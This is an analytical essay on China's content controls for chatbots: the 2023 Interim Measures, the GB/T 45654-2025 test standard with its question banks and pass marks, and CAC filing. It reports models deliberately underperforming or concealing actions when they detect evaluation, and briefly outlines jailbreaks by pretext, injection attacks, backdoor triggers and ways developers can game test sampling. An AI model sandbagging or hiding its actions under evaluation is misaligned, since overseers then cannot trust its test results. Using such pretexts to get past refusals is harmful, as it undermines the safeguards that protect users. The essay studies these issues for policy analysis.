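# Content Controls on Chinese AI Models and What They Show About Controlling AI

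## Chinese AI content rules and the meaning of controllability

Since August 2023, any company that offers an AI chatbot to the public in mainland China has had to keep it from producing political content that the state forbids, along with violent, obscene and other unlawful material. The requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other central government bodies, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Companies must also assess their services for forbidden content and satisfy the regulator before release.

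This is content control, meaning any measure that restricts or shapes what a model says on given subjects. It is also a large test of controllability, the degree to which people can make an AI system behave, and continue to behave, as they specify. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI want developers to be able to control other behaviour too, such as helping to make weapons or acting against an operator's instructions. China has been trying to control models' political speech nationwide, using the threat of penalties.

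### How a language model is made, and why its answers are hard to censor

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in huge amounts of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, which teaches it how to respond and what to decline. A company that puts the model into a product usually adds hidden instructions before the user's words. It usually also adds external filters, which are software outside the model that blocks a user's input, a search result or the model's output.

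Developers can control content at each of these stages, but the resources required differ greatly. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position* that removing a subject from the pre-training data takes enormous computing resources. It is also the deepest form of control, since a model cannot readily produce facts that its training text never contained. Post-training takes less computing and changes the model's weights, but other people can undo the change with further training or find a way around it. Filters and hidden instructions take little computing and are quick to revise, but they are shallow because they leave the model itself unchanged.

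Social media companies have an easier task than AI companies because a post is fixed, so a decision about it holds. *Service-Level Censorship*, by Batke and Edelson, describes how platforms check posts against keyword lists and either delete matches or pass them to a human reviewer. Some words matter only in combination. A censor at a large search engine told an interviewer that "concentration camp" becomes sensitive when it appears next to "Xinjiang".

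A chatbot generates an answer only when somebody asks for it. Wang and Göksel's *AI Alignment Is Censorship* describes language models as probabilistic word predictors. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 200 runs, a tester who asks ten times has about a 95 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a million users asking once each would receive some 5,000 forbidden answers. The state also cannot deter a model with the threat of jail, which keeps many Chinese citizens from posting illegal material.

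In one respect, though, the company is better placed than before, because it trains the model and can change what the model tends to write before anyone types a question. It never helped form its users' opinions.

### Delegated censorship

Chinese regulators extended to chatbots the system that already governed websites and social networks, in which the state holds companies responsible for policing content. Sun and Zhao (2022) named this arrangement in *Delegated Censorship*. They founded an online political publication, tracked which of its articles the censors stopped, ran A/B tests on the articles and interviewed officials. They found that the state leaves much of the work to private internet firms and adjusts its scrutiny to the timing, target and stage of publication. They explain this partly by officials' recognition that their own technical and bureaucratic capacity is limited, and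 partly by the benefits the state sees in tolerating some speech.

Companies get little written guidance. The authorities do send orders on particular cases. In August 2023, for example, they told platforms to remove almost everything about a band called Slap, including merchandise. But blocklists differ between companies and change over time, so Batke and Edelson conclude that companies receive no comprehensive official list. They also suggest that the state might prefer this because companies without a list can't excuse a lapse by saying the content wasn't on it, and so have reason to remove borderline content too.

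Companies also have a commercial reason to censor less, because lively content keeps users on a platform. Batke and Edelson cite work by the social scientist Blake Miller on chat logs from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, which shows the company disobeying directives when obeying would have driven users away. The state therefore checks compliance instead of simply trusting companies. In 2020 the CAC hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build an automated system that would post illicit material on commercial platforms and check how they reacted. Asking a chatbot forbidden questions applies the same method to AI models.

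The penalties can put a company out of business. ChinaFile's *Meatspace* cites a Chinese video streaming company that warned American investors in 2020 that it could be fined, lose its licences or have its whole platform closed, regardless of its efforts to control content. Firms have responded by hiring staff for censorship work. The Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025) counts more than 1.7 million censorship-related job advertisements between 2015 and 2022, though many were for ordinary posts that included some censorship.

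### From news feeds to chatbots

China first extended its content controls to AI with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what each user sees next. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces these rules to 2017, when the Communist Party moved against the news apps of ByteDance, later the owner of TikTok. The apps used an algorithm to choose each reader's stories, and the Party saw itself losing control of the public agenda. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, translated by DigiChina) took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations", and Article 7 gives them primary responsibility for the security of their algorithms. Under Articles 24 and 27, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of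 its algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment.

Much of this was too vague to enforce, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute. But it left the CAC with a working registration system and officials who had dealt with AI companies and learned what was useful to ask for.

The Chinese central government next regulated synthetic media. Its *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) cover text, images, audio and video that software generates or alters, and took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must keep to "the correct political direction" (Article 4) and label output that could mislead the public (Article 17). Article 10 also requires them to review both what users enter and what the system produces, which is the basic design of a chatbot filter. Regulators finished the text on 25 November 2022, five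 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The CAC responded to ChatGPT in April 2023 with a draft regulation that would have required providers to ensure that training data and output were true and accurate, which no one knew how to do. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and the search company Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to invited users, lobbied quietly. The final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers only to take "effective measures" to make training data and output more accurate. The Carnegie Endowment links this retreat to a weak economy and to the discovery that Chinese developers had fallen behind American ones.

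The final text is strict on political content. Article 4 tells providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of virtues, and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. The same sentence also bans terrorist content, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Article 9 makes a provider responsible as the producer of the content, much as a publisher is responsible for what it publishes. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it and remove it. The provider must also correct the model through further training, a step that social media law had no reason to require.

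Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file under the 2022 algorithm rules. The CAC has developed this short clause into a procedure that comes before public release. All these duties apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

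Later rules have added to this base without replacing it. In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued rules, in effect since 15 July, on AI services that offer sustained, human-like emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) still names the 2023 rules as part of the framework behind a national campaign in which authorities removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content. That figure mostly covers what people did with AI tools, such as impersonation and false news, so it is weak evidence of how chatbots answer. However, the CAC reported that under the same campaign the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output.

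### The two senses of anquan

English translations of these rules use both "security" and "safety", usually for the same Chinese word, *anquan*. The official standard for testing generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is subtitled "Basic Safety Requirements" in one English version, while the Carnegie Endowment calls an earlier draft document on the subject "Basic Security Requirements". The Carnegie Endowment warned in an earlier analysis (2024) that the ambiguity often makes it unclear which kind of extreme risk a Chinese writer means.

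Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, wants Chinese engineers to stop using the word *anquan* for both safety and security. Following the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, he defines safety in terms of harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security in terms of harm that the surroundings do to the system. A car whose poor sensors misread the road has a safety problem. If a hacker gets into the same car, it has a security problem, which becomes a safety problem once the brakes fail. Safety and security require different evidence, and a review board that asks only whether the car is *anquan* may check the sensors but overlook the risk of hacking. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, which suggests guarding and protection, for security.

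Political content fits neither half of this scheme well. A chatbot that discusses Taiwanese independence has not malfunctioned in the engineering sense, and nobody has attacked it. Officials want to protect the political order, which Chinese regulation also includes under *anquan*. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) emphasises this point. The testing standard puts violations of core socialist values at the top of its list of 31 risks. A set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

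The China Media Project therefore doubts that Western readers correctly understood a pledge on *anquan* that 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. The English version translated the word as "AI safety and security", and ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standard. This overlap is weaker evidence than the China Media Project suggests, because a company can use the same broad word for political censorship on one occasion and for catastrophic accidents on another. Readers have to judge what *anquan* means in a Chinese text from its list of things to test.

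Sheehan lists "secure/safe and controllable" among eight principles for AI that a government expert committee published in 2019. The synthetic media rules also call for "safe and controllable" technical safeguards, but there the phrase describes a company's precautions around a service. Chinese officials have separately taken up the question of whether people could still correct or stop a highly capable AI system.

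### Whether alignment is censorship

The same methods stop a chatbot from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and from explaining how to build a bomb. Developers collect unwanted questions, train the model to decline them and add a filter to catch what gets through. AI researchers call the general project alignment, which means making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann complain that researchers in their own field associate the word only with good intentions. The techniques work for whoever controls them, and making refusals harder to bypass hinders dissidents as well as bomb-makers.

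Wang and Göksel go further and argue that all alignment is censorship, which they define as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states or corporations. Alignment fits this definition because it makes some outputs less likely and others more likely, and a company chooses which, often under government influence. In one of their American examples, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures in the months before the 2024 presidential election. They also expect companies to censor too much, because a firm whose model writes the text may be liable as its author, while a social network only hosts what others wrote. In China, Article 9 makes that liability explicit.

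The conclusion follows if one accepts the definition. But it is weaker than the slogan makes it sound, because Wang and Göksel accept that censorship is not always objectionable. They mainly object to the flattering word, which they think draws attention to dangerous models and users and away from the power of the companies and states that decide what models may say. They ask for transparency and a way to appeal.

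Batke and Edelson distinguish censorship from content moderation. They call suppression censorship only when a government asks for it and a company faces real consequences for refusing; a platform's own rules are content moderation. The difference matters a good deal to the people affected, because someone who dislikes a platform's rules can use another platform, but someone who dislikes a country's censorship laws may have to leave the country. Still, the distinction classifies restrictions only by their source, so it groups laws against child sexual abuse material with laws against subversion, since governments back both with penalties. Batke and Edelson acknowledge that platforms all over the world enforce local law, and write that China differs in how long and vague its list of prohibited content is.

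Distinguishing the two laws also requires looking at their purposes and remedies. Ball and Hackemann count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor contest it. The second condition also covers private companies, and they cite Elon Musk, who publicly promised to "fix" answers from his company's model Grok that he disagreed with. They concede that societies will keep disagreeing over cases such as hate speech.

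The legitimacy of a content control depends on who sets the rules, for what purpose, and what recourse people have. By that measure, refusing to give a bomb recipe and refusing to answer a question about Tiananmen differ in legitimacy, even when the same code produces both refusals. The Interim Measures are especially weak on recourse. Providers must handle complaints from the public (Article 15), and users may report a service that breaks the rules (Article 18), but neither article entitles anyone to an answer that Article 4 forbids.

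Ball and Hackemann reject the libertarian view that developers should stop restricting models altogether, because unrestricted models would help criminals and terrorists and because the stakes rise as AI systems act with less supervision. The case for that view, as they present it, is that nobody expects Microsoft to check Word documents for harmful passages, and that a working jailbreak, an input designed to make a model break its own restrictions, could help people under repressive governments as a VPN does. Rejecting the view seems right, but it means accepting tools for restricting models that work equally well for a censor. Someone who finds the Chinese rules indefensible can still learn from them how well those tools work, since a regulator's motives don't affect how often a trained refusal fails.

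### Six questions about controllability

A model can be easy to control in one way and hard to control in another, so a single verdict on whether Chinese AI is "under control" would leave out most of what matters. Six questions help distinguish these kinds of control.

1. Does the model comply in ordinary use? The obvious measure is the refusal rate, the share of test questions that a model declines to answer. It captures hard censorship, which is refusing or blocking an answer, and misses soft censorship, where the model gives an answer that omits or distorts key facts.

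2. Does it still answer what it should? A model that declined everything would never break a content rule, and nobody would use it. Over-refusal, declining questions that the model is supposed to answer, is the likely failing of a company that faces vague rules and heavy penalties.

3. Does it comply under pressure? Users rephrase, invent stories and claim authority they do not have. Wang and Göksel give the case of a person who wants to know how to break into a house and tells the chatbot that he is the landlord.

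4. Does control last once others hold the weights? Many Chinese developers release open weights, model parameters that anyone can download, run or modify. The company's external filters stay behind on its own servers. Batke and Edelson report that the same Chinese chatbot gives more censored answers on a server in China than on one abroad, although some models carry part of the censorship with them in the weights.

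5. Can an outsider verify it? Regulators in China can demand explanations of training data and algorithms under Article 19. Other people mostly have the model's answers to go on, and Wang and Göksel note that retraining a model to check a developer's account of it would cost too much for almost anyone.

6. Does it extend from speech to actions and aims? China's earlier AI rules dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data, as IAPP's *China's new AI rules* puts it, whereas AI agents now use software and accounts on a person's behalf, and security researchers have manipulated some of them into unauthorised actions. A filter can compare a sentence with a list of forbidden subjects. It is much less clear what it should compare a long series of actions with, when each step looks harmless and the harm lies in where they lead.

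## What the national standard requires developers to test

The Interim Measures specify what providers' models must not generate, but not how to check whether a model complies. The method is in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs to 44 pages, more than half of which describe how to check compliance. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. One purpose of the standard is to support the filing that the CAC requires before public release.

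### Legal status

The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended, so a company does not break the law simply by departing from it. The main chapters set out what providers "shall" do, but the list of risks and most of the test figures are in two appendices. The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels both appendices *ziliaoxing* (for information), meaning they impose no requirements of their own.

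An earlier version, a technical document that TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's standards body, issued in February 2024, was stricter in form. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) made the risk list part of the requirements, put the test figures in the main text, and required three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign each in-house assessment. That May, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) moved the test figures to a reference appendix and dropped the signatures. The final text returned one figure, the 90 percent pass mark for a model's answers, to the main chapters.

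It is hard to tell how much the softer form matters. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the May 2024 draft, Bit Wise thought the standard might become binding in practice. Bit Wise's view seems more likely for the question tests. The CAC decides whether a service may launch and runs its own tests, so a company that ignored the figures would be taking a large risk.

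### The 31 risks

Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates core socialist values, has eight entries. Seven follow the bans in Article 4 of the Interim Measures: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, and false information. The eighth covers any other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

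The second group covers discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, plus a ninth category for any other discrimination. The next groups cover five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets, and seven violations of individual rights, such as defamation, breach of privacy and harm to someone's physical or mental health. The last two risks are answers that are grossly inaccurate and answers that contain no serious error but don't help the user. These apply only to services with high safety needs, such as medical information or the control of critical infrastructure.

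Four of the 31 entries are catch-alls, so a developer can't determine from the list everything it has to test for. The other entries are brief. The standard doesn't explain what harms the national image, and it contains no sample questions.

The standard also gives more weight to the first two groups of risks. The keyword lists and refusal tests have to cover only the 17 risks in those groups, and those risks need more test questions than the rest. Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the bottom line, which is broadly right, though nine of the 17 risks concern discrimination, which developers in many countries also test for. The standard has no separate entry for weapons or hacking, and it omits a clause on such dangers that TC260 had included in its 2024 document.

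### Training data

Before a company collects training data from a source, it must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not collect from that source. It checks again after collection and may not use the data if it exceeds the same limit. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset, and "illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to the 29 risks in the first four groups.

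The company must still filter everything it has collected, using keywords, human checks or classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. The 5 percent figure therefore does not allow 5 percent of a training set to be forbidden material. Appendix B describes how to test the filtered data. Staff examine at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software scans at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

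Those margins are large at the scale of a language model's training data. Two percent of a billion documents is 20 million, so a model can meet the standard and still have learned a good deal about forbidden subjects. If a company also uses the same classifier to filter its data and to run the software check, the check will miss the same coded phrases that the filter missed. The sample that people check offers some protection against this.

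The standard allows companies to train on foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but it gives no ratio. It counts material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign. TC260's 2024 document banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, but the final standard dropped this ban. The change is a concession to developers, who need large amounts of good text and would otherwise have to exclude much of the foreign internet.

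CSET's doubts about enforcement apply most strongly to these data rules. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements to trace data and respect intellectual property are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies can hide data that breaks the rules. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly argued for lighter control of training data and more restrictions on output.

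### Safety annotation

In this standard, annotation means producing labelled examples that teach a model how to respond. Developers must write separate rules for functional annotation, which makes a model more capable, and safety annotation, which makes its answers safer. They must train and examine annotators, and the person who writes an example may not review it. Reviewers may check only a sample of the functional examples, but at least one reviewer must approve each safety example.

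A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), recommends at least 200 safety examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total. It also recommends that safety examples make up at least 3 percent of all annotations. According to Bit Wise, an earlier draft set that share at 30 percent. If more than 5 percent of the safety examples fail the safety check, the company must discard the batch.

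The companion standard includes two sample questions, neither of them about politics. In one, a user asks how to download pirated software. The approved response declines, cites China's Copyright Law and suggests free legal alternatives. For training methods that teach a model to prefer one response to another, the standard also gives a bad response that offers download addresses. The other question is about building a perpetual motion machine. But the annotation rules must show annotators how to write "positive guiding" responses to risky prompts, and a model trained on such examples learns to redirect the user as well as decline.

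### The question banks and pass marks

Once the model exists, the developer checks its answers using test question banks, which are sets of questions that the developer must keep and update. Appendix B describes three banks and a library of forbidden keywords for filtering and checking text.

| Material | Minimum size | Minimum updating | Sample for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | weekly | none | none |
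| Content questions | 2,000 | monthly | 1,000 marked by people, 1,000 by software | at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | monthly | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | monthly | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The qualified rate is the share of sampled outputs that contain none of the 31 risks, and it must be at least 90 percent. Refusals and harmless answers both count toward it. Up to 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 may therefore contain forbidden content, a surprisingly loose limit for a state that treats such content as a threat to national security.

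The qualified rate seems to apply to the model without its external filters. A note in the main text defines model-generated content as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to reach 90 percent by adding a filter that catches an unrestricted model's bad answers before they reach the user. The standard is less clear about the refusal tests, where a tester might count a block by a filter as a refusal.

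### Why a model cannot simply refuse all politics

A chatbot that declined every question about China would do very well on the questions it should refuse but fail on those it should answer. The questions to answer must include at least 20 on each of nine Chinese subjects: the country's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs (people the state honours for dying in its service). At least 80 more must deal with gender, age, occupation and health. In a bank of 500, at least 180 questions would therefore be on the Chinese subjects, and a model that refused them all would refuse at least 36 percent of the bank, well over the limit of 5 percent.

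The model therefore has to distinguish between questions on the same subject. For instance, it should be able to explain how the National People's Congress works but decline to write a leaflet calling for its overthrow. The main text requires the model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. This leaves hard cases open, such as a neutral question about what happened in Beijing in June 1989, which few Chinese companies would want their chatbot to answer fully. The developer decides whether to put such a question in the bank of questions to refuse, the bank of questions to answer, or neither.

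An answer can also pass without being complete. The test on the second set counts refusals, and the qualified rate counts forbidden content, so a model can satisfy both by giving the official account of an event and omitting the rest. Providers must take technical measures to make answers more accurate, but an assessor checks this by looking at the company's technical plan. One of the criteria for accuracy is agreement with "mainstream perception". The tests therefore discourage hard censorship on many subjects but give developers a reason to use soft censorship.

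The protection against over-refusal is coarse, too. If a bank of 500 questions has only the minimum 20 on history, a model can refuse all 20 and still have a refusal rate of 4 percent. Developers of specialised models have more freedom. The developer of a medical chatbot may leave subjects unrelated to medicine out of this bank, as long as it adds them to the questions to refuse, so the chatbot may decline all questions about politics.

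### How a model below the pass mark can pass

The developer writes the questions, and the standard fixes only some of the mix. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 content questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20:

$$17 \times 50 + 14 \times 20 = 850 + 280 = 1{,}130$$

This leaves 870 of the 2,000 questions for the developer to distribute as it likes. Suppose a model gives forbidden answers to 15 percent of difficult questions and never to easy ones. If all 2,000 questions are difficult, its qualified rate is 85 percent and it fails. If the developer makes the 870 free questions easy, the same model gives about 170 forbidden answers and passes with a qualified rate of 91.5 percent.

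The pass marks also apply to overall results, with no minimum for any single risk. A model could give a forbidden answer to all 50 questions about separatism and still have a qualified rate of 97.5 percent if all its other answers were acceptable. A model that answered all 20 separatism questions in a refusal bank of 500 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96 percent.

Chance matters as well, particularly in the refusal test with its 300 questions. Take a model that truly refuses 93 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, 2 points short of the pass mark. To pass, it may answer no more than 15 of the 300. On average it will answer 21, but the number varies from one draw to the next. If each question has an independent 7 percent chance of getting an answer, the chance of 15 answers or fewer is

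$$P(X \le 15) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{300}{k}\, 0.07^{k} \times 0.93^{300-k} \approx 0.103$$

or about one in ten. A developer whose model fails can draw another 300 questions. Over *n* independent draws, the chance of passing at least once is

$$1 - 0.897^{n}$$

which comes to 42 percent for five draws and 66 percent for ten. The standard sets no limit on the number of draws and has no rule that a failed draw counts against the model.

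Assuming independent draws favors the developer. If the developer keeps drawing from one bank of 500, and the model answers the same 35 questions every time, the samples overlap heavily and the chance of passing on any one draw falls to about 3 percent. But it would be simpler for the developer to replace some of the 35 questions at the next monthly update.

Sampling error can also cause a compliant developer's model to fail. A model that refuses exactly 95 percent of such questions passes on a single random sample only about 57 percent of the time, while one that refuses 97 percent passes about 98 percent of the time. A careful company will therefore aim above 95 percent, and the Chinese technology company NetEase recommends 97 percent, according to Bit Wise.

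### Backdoors, updates and models on devices

Developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase that someone planted in the training data. Ordinary test questions are unlikely to contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass every test in the table. Developers must deal with any backdoor they find, for example by further training or by making the model "unlearn" the behaviour. This duty is new in the final text; the May 2024 draft mentioned backdoor attacks only as something to watch for in users' input. The standard does not specify a detection method, and assessors check only that the company has a plan and records of its inspections.

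The company must assess the model again after an "important" update or upgrade. This is sensible because further training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. But the standard doesn't define "important", so a company that releases small changes every week has to judge for itself when they add up to an important update.

Once a service is running, the company must screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden content. TC260's 2024 document called for suspension after three such inputs in a row or five in a day. Under the final text, each company chooses its own limit and announces it to users. Companies also need enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, who must keep up with national policy and analyse complaints.

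The final standard adds rules for models that run on a phone or another device. Such a model can work without sending questions to the company's servers, where external filters normally run, so the provider has to put a security module on the device. The module checks output against keywords and keeps logs, which it must be able to upload when the device is online or let someone export locally. The user has to activate the service through an official channel, and the provider sends new keywords and security patches whenever the device connects. If a user ignores a major update for a long time, the provider must send several reminders, but the standard doesn't require it to switch off the old model.

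These rules depend on the provider staying in contact with the device, so they cannot restrict a person who downloads open weights and runs them with other software.

### What the tests leave out

The developer writes the questions, sets the criteria for judging the answers and usually marks them itself. Under TC260's 2024 document, a company could hire an outside agency to do the assessment instead, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that practically nobody did.

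Developers may also train on the questions they later test with. The standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model, and then testing the model again. It does not require the final test to use questions the model has not seen. Machine-learning researchers normally keep test material out of training, because a model can learn the right response to particular questions without learning the general rule. Monthly updates to the banks reduce this problem, but a developer can meet the update requirement by changing only a few questions.

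The standard does not require anyone to try to make the model fail. Bit Wise made this criticism of the 2024 draft, and it still applies to the final text. In Bit Wise's hypothetical example, a model declines a direct question about the Tiananmen protests. The user then claims to be studying how foreign media spread misinformation about the protests, and the model supplies the forbidden details as examples of false reporting. A model with this weakness could pass every question test in the standard. Bit Wise adds that tricks this simple do not work on Chinese chatbots on the market, and that a service usually closes the conversation after a refusal. So developers defend against such tricks, but the standard's pass marks don't measure how well those defenses work.

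Two passages in the final text come close to requiring adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The first defines the bank of risky questions as questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", so building one means looking for weaknesses. But the standard gives the bank only as an example of a measure a developer may take, and sets no minimum size or pass mark for it. The second requires developers to monitor input continuously and prevent malicious attacks, including adversarial attacks and injection attacks, which hide instructions in the input. An assessor checks for a monitoring system, a plan for detecting attacks and a set of logs, but the standard does not require anyone to attack the model and report how often the attack works.

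The tests are also limited to single questions and answers. They don't include long conversations, in which a user can approach a subject gradually, or many repetitions of the same question, which could catch a rare bad answer. Unlike the 2024 versions, the final text requires the question banks to include every language the service supports. But it sets no minimum for each language, so a few English questions among 2,000 Chinese ones would apparently be enough. The tests don't cover what a model does when it operates software for a user.

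TC260 has since described some of these dangers itself. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the CAC's guidance, warns that attackers can insert malicious instructions that make a model bypass its safeguards and produce illegal content. It also reports that some models, when they detect that they are being evaluated, have deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Such behavior makes any safety test harder to trust, even one with far better questions. This is probably a minor problem for tests of political content, since no one has shown that models try to hide what they would say about Taiwan, but it would matter a great deal in a test for dangerous abilities.

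Outsiders can rarely check a developer's results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covering 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and only nine of those had results published by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them in private. The national standard does little to change this, because it requires providers to tell users about a service's limitations but not its test scores.

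In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had begun work on a separate safety benchmark for AI models. It is meant to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. If the state writes the questions and keeps them secret, developers will not be able to choose easy ones or train on them.

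## How regulators approve and supervise AI services

Even if a chatbot does well on its developer's own tests, the CAC has it questioned before launch and doesn't publish the questions. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise reconstructed the procedure from official documents and from April to June 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through it. The accounts conflict in places, partly because the procedure kept changing.

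### From algorithm registration to filing

A company normally starts with algorithm registration, an older procedure created by the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The *Compliance Filing Guide for Generative AI Services*, a Chinese handbook for companies by Cui, Fan and colleagues, lists three documents that the company submits online to the central CAC: an account of how it meets its responsibility for the algorithm's security, a self-assessment, and a description for the public. The CAC publishes only some of the information that the online form requires. Sheehan, in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found in the CAC's user manual that companies must list their training datasets and state whether the input data include biometric or identity information. Even so, Bit Wise's sources considered algorithm registration easy and largely a formality. The 2022 rules allow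 a company to register up to ten working days after launch, so the drafters almost certainly did not intend registration to keep products off the market.

Chatbots and image generators for the public must then go through filing, which is much harder. The Interim Measures don't describe this second procedure, which the CAC developed in practice alongside the older system. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still describes a "dual filing" requirement for generative AI products.

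For filing, the company submits its documents offline to the provincial office of the CAC. They consist of an application form and five attachments:

1. a safety self-assessment report
2. the model's service agreement
3. the rules for annotating training data
4. the list of keywords that the service blocks
5. the set of questions for testing the model

The company also creates test accounts so that officials can question the model before release. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company trains the model further and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other institutions, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Sources also disagreed on whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents to Beijing, so practice may differ by province.

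Local subsidies also suggest how much harder filing is than registration. Many Chinese cities and districts pay companies that complete these procedures, and Cui, Fan and colleagues collected the rates. Chengdu's high-tech zone pays 500,000 yuan for filing a generative AI service and 50,000 yuan for registering a synthetic media algorithm. Wuxi's maximum payments also differ by a factor of ten, and Zhuhai's are 250,000 and 20,000 yuan. Local industrial policy affects these sums, so they are only a rough guide to the work involved. The payments also give companies a reason to seek approval besides the fear of penalties.

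### Which services need approval

The Interim Measures require filing only for services that can sway or mobilise the public, but in practice the requirement covers nearly all generative AI open to the public in mainland China, including models that other companies' software can use through an application programming interface (API).

Models that stay inside a laboratory do not have to be filed. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 percent had completed filing. Academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the other 245 would have been about 56 percent.

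As written, the Interim Measures don't cover tools that a company sells only to other businesses for their staff to use. But industry insiders told Bit Wise that regulators interpret the scope broadly and may include some of these products. Services offered only abroad are exempt. Bit Wise thought the burden of filing might lead some companies to focus on business customers, or to launch overseas while they waited for approval at home.

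If an app uses someone else's model and that model has already completed filing, the app's provider only has to register with the local CAC office and explain which service the app uses. This saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of times. But this approach relies on the model behaving in the app as it did in the test, and an app developer can add hidden instructions that change its answers.

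### The dispute over registration and licensing

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether these procedures amount to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reported lawyers' observations that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, rather than obtain a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. If Sheehan is right, the state already decides which models reach the public, and could one day use that power to hold back a model with dangerous abilities.

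Some evidence supports Zhang's view. The CAC allowed 11 companies to launch on 31 August 2023, only 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of applications and might use the thorough procedure only for high-risk models. The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, also suggests simple record-keeping. Sheehan notes that China has *bei'an* systems for construction projects, published books and the colours of cars.

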